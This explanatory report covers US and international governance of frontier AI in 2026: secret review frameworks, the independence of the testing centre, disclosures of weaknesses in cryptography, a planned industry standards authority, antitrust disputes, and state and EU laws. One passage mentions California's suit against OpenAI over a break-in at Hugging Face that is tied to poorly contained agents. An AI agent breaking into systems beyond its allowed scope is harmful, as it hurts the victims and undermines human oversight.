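In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump asked developers to give the government early access to frontier models. According to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), officials had spent months fighting over the order, and an earlier draft had a much longer review window. By early July the government was negotiating with companies over benchmarks, timelines and who should get access to new models in the United States and abroad.

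The White House finished the resulting framework by its deadline of 1 August. Officials then previewed it for selected technology companies but generally left out smaller and open-source developers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

In early September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right sent the White House a letter asking it to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two technology policy groups, led the letter. The coalition argued that secrecy strengthens the largest developers while everyone else works without knowing the rules.

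If a large developer knows roughly which test results will bring a model under review, it can run similar tests during training, fix problems early and plan its launch around the review. A smaller competitor without that knowledge has to guess, and may announce a launch date before learning that officials want to see its model. Investors may then prefer the large developer because it knows what triggers a review.

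The White House may have begun with the largest companies because they build most of the models the framework is meant to cover. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, so some of the excluded developers may have no review to prepare for, but they cannot be sure without seeing the text.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how voluntary the arrangement is. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several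 models.

VandeHei did not name the models or say whether the agency had found a danger in each. If he is right, government reviews have affected more releases than is publicly known, which would reassure anyone who doubted that testing had consequences. But a developer can hardly challenge a rejection without knowing the standard, and its competitors cannot tell whether officials apply the same standard to them.

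### The testing centre and the White House

CAISI, the American testing centre, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The new name therefore does not mean that the centre tests only machines more intelligent than people.

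The centre has had trouble keeping a leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST, the parent institute, has also been the centre's acting director.

At about the time of the first dismissal, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to both men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Cairncross's office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their models from Britain. He therefore helped run the American testing centre and decide when its British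 counterpart could begin work.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The arrangement they described is looser than the planned transfer of three people, but the two accounts are broadly consistent.

The centre was never fully independent, because it belongs to a department whose secretary answers to the president. But it had some distance from the officials who decide which companies may receive a model and who promote American leadership in AI. Critics worry that with less distance, officials might change or play down its findings to please the technology industry. They do not claim that anyone has already altered a result.

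Developers also have reason to care about this. A company gives the centre models with weakened safeguards and tells it about problems that could embarrass the company or help a competitor. It may volunteer less if the same officials could later negotiate with it over its releases. A company in a dispute with the White House might fear an unfairly harsh assessment, and the public might fear that a favoured company will get an unfairly mild one.

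A foreign government can save its own testers time by accepting American test results, but only if it believes that politics did not influence them. Otherwise it will want to repeat the tests, which takes up more of the developers' time.

The centre's decision to stop publishing its reports makes these doubts harder to settle. Congress began asking about it in August. When a tester publishes its methods and results, other researchers can criticise weak work and notice conclusions that do not fit the evidence. Without publication, even an honest tester struggles to prove that nobody interfered.

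A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. Some people outside government think that closer ties to the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

The centre needs more money. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may want a single strong federal tester partly because it opposes separate rules in each state, but it was still asking for a better-equipped body than the government had provided.

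### What needs to stay secret

Governments have sound reasons to keep their test questions and dangerous findings confidential. An enemy who saw a detailed test of hacking abilities could learn which attacks American agencies fear most.

The Associated Press compares AI testing with crash tests, in which government researchers run cars into walls and share the data with the public. The comparison is useful for thinking about independence but less useful for thinking about publication, because details of how a model gets into a computer network could help an attacker, while crash-test data is of little use to someone who wants to cause a crash.

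Most of the information developers want from the framework is less sensitive. The White House could publish the types of model the framework covers, who makes decisions, how long they may take and how a company can object, while keeping the test questions, exact thresholds and dangerous results secret. Britain's institute has shown that this kind of separation is possible by publishing a fairly full account of how it tests models while withholding sensitive findings.

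Even if the White House published the framework, it would still have to say what happens when a company breaks its promises. In September, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them. On 9 October, however, his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times described this as a possible shift in Trump's opposition to binding requirements.

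### The cryptography disclosures

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank logins, private messages and military communications secret. While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of it. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026).

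According to VandeHei, the talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress on the relevant mathematics than the companies had expected. The models had not broken the encryption.

On 2 December the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office publicly warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The agencies did not consider the threat immediate or widespread. The NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to newer encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer standards.

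Eight companies backed the guidance the same day, in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. They included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose products much of the world would need to update. Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved up their own transitions by several years, to the first half of 2027.

Confidential contact helped in two ways. First, it gave officials time to prepare advice before potential attackers learned there was anything to look for. Operators could follow the advice without knowing the details of the weaknesses, because the remedy was to switch to standards without those weaknesses. Second, the government heard from several competitors. One company's discovery might have been luck with a single model, but similar progress at three companies suggested a general change in what AI could do, which no company could easily have concluded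 alone.

The arrangement worked less well once the public knew about it. According to Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the agencies did not name the affected systems, and Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, was "fairly surprised" by such a rare warning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, called the disclosure messy and confusing. Without details, people online made increasingly dire guesses, including that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. The companies issued their statement of 5 December after a week of this speculation.

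In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security expert Soghoian (2026) proposed a middle course in which the government briefs independent cryptographers and lets them talk about what they learn. They could reassure the public without publishing a method of attack, although each person briefed would add some risk of a leak. Soghoian also wants NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks other people's codes, so the public may wonder whether it has a reason to keep a weakness quiet.

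### The disputed pause

It is still unclear whether the companies stopped any of this research. The accounts published in early December differ on what the government asked for and what happened next.

| Date | Source | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security; they announced no pause |
| 6 December | VandeHei | The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it was unclear whether all of them did |
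| 7 December | Soghoian, citing Reuters | The NSA had already imposed a halt and proposed rules for future research |
| 8 December | The NSA, as reported in Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* | The agency pushed back on the reports and said it was not slowing AI |

Some of these accounts are compatible. A company can pause one line of research without announcing it, and the NSA could ask for that without slowing AI as a whole. But the public cannot tell whether the government requested a halt or imposed one. Most likely the government did ask for some kind of pause, since two news organisations reported it and the companies did not deny it in their statement. There is much less evidence about how far each company complied.

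The government had a serious reason to ask for a pause. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work and use it to break encryption. The companies are responsible for their own security, so the government could not be sure the findings were safe from theft. A pause would at least limit how much there was to steal.

Anthropic and OpenAI argued that American companies are not the only ones doing such research, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian agrees that telling the companies to stop would be unwise and ineffective. The companies' commercial interest in keeping control of their research does not make their argument wrong. The argument is stronger against a long ban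 than against a short pause while defenders repair their systems.

Judging by what is public, the companies made most of the decisions themselves. They chose how to restrict access, how to secure their most capable models, and which safeguards to add to stop those models from helping develop new attacks. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates when they discovered weaknesses. Keeping the methods secret makes sense, but without the dates, nobody outside the companies and the government can check whether they reported the weaknesses "promptly".

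Officials may know much more and may have set conditions in private. Other governments are in a weaker position. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned reporting the weaknesses to the United States and named no other government, although banks, hospitals and ministries in other countries also rely on the cryptography that protects the internet.

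## Can industry standards or law do what voluntary dialogue has not?

A law can bind developers that would rather not take part and punish those that refuse to cooperate. European Union law lets officials examine a frontier model without its developer's consent and order it off the market. California and New York can demand information but not access, Britain has no comparable law, and as of December 2026 Congress had not passed any of the bills before it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, which could act sooner than a legislature but might have little power over companies that did not join.

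### What the company leaders asked for

In 2026 the heads of three leading developers each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the first, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June. In it, he describes political institutions as slow and proposes going further than President Trump's executive order by making tests compulsory for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that rivals would accuse him of seeking strict rules to lock in Anthropic's lead.

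Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI had published theirs by mid-July. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted one American-led body to set standards, certify that companies met them and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release outright, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Hassabis preferred a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American brokerage industry funds and a federal agency supervises.

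Amodei's proposals grew more detailed over the year. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five elements for a federal law:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors
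- control over the general pace of frontier development

Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company made sacrifices to take these steps, which makes the proposals more credible, but it can reverse the steps whenever it likes.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

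OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The idea came from a proposal by Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would now go ahead without government oversight, a large change from the original proposal.

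The developers had first wanted federal involvement. The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had opposed new regulation. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against the standards body itself (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting.

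The authority's four main tasks would be to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. Spelling out the commitments could be especially useful, because Google and its critics argued for months over whether an "experimental" release counted as deployment. A common definition would have settled the matter immediately.

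The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members wanted to supplement the resources of CAISI, the government's testing centre, because they doubted it had enough for increasingly complex tests. Doing so could help an underfunded agency or give the administration an excuse to leave it underfunded.

Independence may be hard to achieve even with respected people in charge. The group discussed Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, as possible scientific advisers, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list. Both know the subject very well, but the body they would advise certifies organisations like METR and sets standards for OpenAI.

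In late September the three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have done so by early December. The published accounts leave open who would have to join and what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules, the two questions that matter most to a government.

### How FINRA differs

Federal law requires almost every American firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA. FINRA writes rules for these firms, inspects them, and can fine brokers or expel them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe FINRA as a self-regulatory body supervised by a federal agency.

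The planned authority would copy FINRA's funding and its use of industry expertise, but without a new law it would lack the compulsory membership and public supervision that make FINRA's rules enforceable. A broker that FINRA expels loses its livelihood, while a developer expelled by the new authority could keep selling its models.

An industry standard would have some force. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026) points out in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* that members of a standards organisation can agree not to deploy a product found to be unsafe. Insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that do not meet an approved standard, and a bank or hospital could insist on certified models. But this pressure works best on companies that sell to cautious customers, and it would do little about a developer that gives its model away.

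The companies' case is mainly that they know which tests are informative, can pay the staff, and can act faster because they do not have to wait for a divided Congress. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes a broader argument for self-regulatory organisations. It describes AI risk as a collective action problem, in which each company needs to know that its rivals will bear the same burdens. However, the essay recommends that these organisations be under federal supervision, so it supports Hassabis's original idea better than the version the companies were planning by September.

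Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. At a conference in Amsterdam the same month, Nick Clegg criticised the companies' plans to police themselves. Clegg had complained in 2024, when he worked for Meta, about having to satisfy testers in every country, so he was not a regular advocate of more oversight.

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf explains more fully why such arrangements tend to disappoint. Amodei had compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic with the supervision of banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. He does not think Amodei is insincere. In a longer essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that commercial competition can make AI's risks worse, but notes that Anthropic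 was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A chief executive in that position has strong reasons to stop short of any rule that would end the company's lead.

Some people in the industry worried instead that the authority would be too strong. It would decide which models counted as frontier models and therefore needed assessment. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, but they might later be subject to standards they had not helped to write. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and thought companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies to show that they were responding to public concern.

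### What rivals may lawfully agree

Any joint standard also has to comply with antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by looking at the agreement's actual effect on competition.

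According to Hovenkamp, courts usually judge genuine standard setting under the rule of reason and nearly always approve it when the process is reasonable. Some 600 private organisations set standards in the United States, for everything from electrical wiring to medical devices. To win, a challenger must show that the organisation has market power and that its standard limits competition on price or quality. A body that covers a whole industry usually has market power, so the dispute is mostly about its conduct.

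In the leading case, a manufacturer of commercial refrigerators sued the National Sanitation Foundation after it rejected the company's design, and lost. The foundation's requirements were objectively reasonable, manufacturers could read them before selling a product, and states could use them in their own safety rules. The court required proof that the foundation had treated the manufacturer worse than its competitors, or that its conduct as a whole was plainly anticompetitive.

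Two other cases show how a safety body can get into trouble. In one, makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires, organised votes inside a fire-safety association to keep out plastic conduit regardless of its merits. In the other, competitors used false statements to get an engineering society to disapprove a rival's valve. The planned AI authority could run the same risk if its founders wrote a standard that open-weight models could not meet without a good safety reason for doing so.

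| Agreement between developers | Likely position under American antitrust law |
|---|---|
| A common test for help with biological weapons, published in advance and open to all | Ordinarily lawful |
| Warnings about a jailbreak, used only to fix safeguards | Ordinarily lawful, if the companies do not also exchange commercial plans |
| A promise not to deploy models that fail a reasonable safety standard | Usually lawful, but a court would look at how the members set the standard |
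| A standard designed to exclude one group of competitors | Risky |
| A bare agreement to improve models more slowly | Very risky |

Hovenkamp thinks an agreement of the last kind is unlikely to work, because competitors would choose the amount of innovation that made them the most money, which is almost certainly less than the right amount. He allows that a serious enough threat might persuade a court otherwise. One precedent he cites arose from a Justice Department suit that accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete over pollution controls. The carmakers settled in 1969, so the case is a warning to AI developers but is little guide to how a judge would treat an agreement meant to protect the public.

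### The slowdown lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay that urged the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, responded favourably that day. On 18 September, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

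Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law, and OpenAI's policy chief later confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies therefore knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway, and are seeking an injunction and triple damages.

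The case has weaknesses. Rivals can publicly favour the same policy without having made an agreement, and OpenAI's confirmation concerned joint safety work, which can be lawful. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models four days after the plaintiffs sued, so subscribers may struggle to show what they lost. The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

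Even a weak case can discourage cooperation. A company's lawyers may advise it to say less to competitors while a claim for triple damages is pending, even about matters that are lawful to discuss. Acting alone is safer, because section 1 applies only to agreements. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November, Amodei called the company's measures "voluntary and unilateral".

### A waiver or clearer guidance

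The companies' request for protection from antitrust law met resistance from several sides. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration objected that an exemption would protect the largest companies from competitors, Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) made a similar charge in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request "a ruse".

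Part of the disagreement is about how much the companies want. Amodei publicly asked for a narrow waiver covering conversations. Law360 describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown. A government could sensibly grant the narrow waiver and refuse the broad exemption.

It may not need to grant either. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue to stop them. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Such guidance would be timely because the Justice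 Department and the FTC are already rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Companies can learn from guidance when the government will sue, but guidance, unlike an exemption, does not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from going to court. A judge may find the agencies' view persuasive but does not have to follow it. Clear guidance would probably be enough for sharing jailbreaks and agreeing on tests. If governments want developers to slow down together, a law requiring it would be safer than permission to arrange it privately.

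### What existing and proposed laws give governments

Laws on frontier AI differ in whether they give officials information about a model, access to the model itself, or the power to keep it off the market. They also differ in the penalties a company faces if it refuses to comply.

| Law or proposal | Status, December 2026 | Information and access | Power to block a model | If a company refuses |
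|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Documents on request, incident reports, and access for official evaluations | Yes | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | In force | Published safety framework and model reports; incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | Much like California's, with faster incident reporting | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
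| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Federal evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Yes, if passed | Nothing yet |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Federal evaluations | Yes, if passed; advanced models would need approval before release | Nothing yet |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, if passed | Nothing yet |
| Britain | No frontier AI law | Whatever companies agree to provide | No | Nothing |

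The European Union's AI Act has special rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is one of them. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. If a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it has complied, the European Commission can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. It gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, three years after the first voluntary commitments at the White House.

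The Act does not require approval before release, and a company can choose how to comply. The easiest way is to follow the code of practice, which developers lobbied over heavily. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

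Refusing to sign the code differs from refusing to join a voluntary testing scheme because Meta must still obey the Act and show by some other means that it does. The Commission warned that companies that did not sign might face more requests for information.

**California and New York.** Governor Newsom vetoed a strict AI bill by Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, then signed Wiener's narrower Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counted three states with laws of this kind by August 2026.

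These laws turn some of the Seoul promises into legal duties. A company that published no framework in 2025 faced only criticism, but in California it now risks a fine. But the laws do not let officials test models, and the fines are small. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue. The European maximum would be $300 million. In the two-developer example, a fine changes a firm's choice only if it exceeds what the firm gains by withholding its model, and a $1 million fine may well be less than one day's sales.

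Three major federal proposals were under discussion in Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.

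The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would intervene most in the companies. It would put government evaluators inside them, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. This resembles Amodei's November proposal, except that the evaluators would work for the government. Most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. At the pace Britain's institute measured in February, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in those 18 months.

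None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Trump has rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", Fortune reported.

The Labour Party has governed Britain since July 2024 without passing the testing law it promised during the Bletchley summit, so AISI still needs the companies' consent to test their models.

### Suing after the harm

A state can also act under laws not written for AI. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the state wins, other developers will have a financial reason to contain their agents better, even if no regulator has told them how.

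Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, believes that existing law, the courts and the FTC can deal with dangerous AI products. Hovenkamp doubts this because so many organisations set safety standards in advance for buildings, electrical goods and medical devices, which he writes would be hard to explain if suing afterwards were enough. A lawsuit also needs an identifiable victim and a defendant who can pay. A break-in at one company meets those conditions, but the catastrophes that worried governments at Bletchley do not.

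### Would binding rules work better?

Equal treatment is the best reason to make cooperation compulsory, because no developer covered by the law could then win customers by skipping a test. ARI wants the federal government to hold every covered developer's safety framework to minimum standards. That would address the gaps found in most companies' frameworks, which lacked good practices that a competitor had already adopted. The public seems to support regulation, as Lawfare cites a figure of 80% of American adults who want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress is slower.

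Binding rules would restrain officials as well as companies. ARI says the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Under the voluntary system, US officials therefore already have some of a regulator's powers without its duties, so rejecting regulation would not leave companies free to release their models. A statute could require officials to publish their criteria, decide by a deadline and allow appeals.

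The objection that laws are too rigid is more serious for AI than for most industries. Hovenkamp thinks legislation is too political, with too many interest groups involved, and too slow for a technology that changes this quickly. Computing thresholds can become outdated, since a developer that finds a more efficient way to train may build a dangerous model below the limit. A legislature can reduce this problem by writing general duties into the law and leaving the tests to a standards body that can revise them. FINRA works roughly this way, and Europe's code of practice serves a similar purpose.

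But a law may require companies to follow standards that have not been written. Jeff Tomkowitz of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, complained to New York's city council that proposed bills would do this, and warned that broad definitions could cover ordinary business software (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). The Chamber has an interest in lighter regulation, and the bills covered far more than frontier models. His point about timing still applies to the federal proposals, which would need detailed standards from a regulator that does not exist.

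That regulator would also need people who can judge a frontier model. The federal testing centre has a small budget and has lost two directors in a year, and all three proposals would place the new body in the same department. A weak regulator with the power to block models could hold up safe ones and approve dangerous ones that the public then trusts. Congress would have to provide money and competitive salaries along with the legal powers. Britain built a respected testing institute in about two years, which suggests that this is possible.

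Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, which is why critics suspect the leading developers' motives. California and New York try to address this by applying their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that such thresholds spare them. For instance, a large customer may require a small company to meet the same standards. Even so, a startup with little revenue is unlikely to train a frontier model, because the largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The danger of entrenching big companies is greater if they write the standards themselves.

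A law's geographic reach depends on how much a developer would lose by staying out of the market it covers. The EU can regulate any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model, but Meta kept some of its Llama models out of Europe in 2024 because it considered the rules unpredictable. If Britain acted alone, it might lose the early access to models that developers now give it by agreement. American law would reach most of the leading developers directly but would have much less effect on Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.
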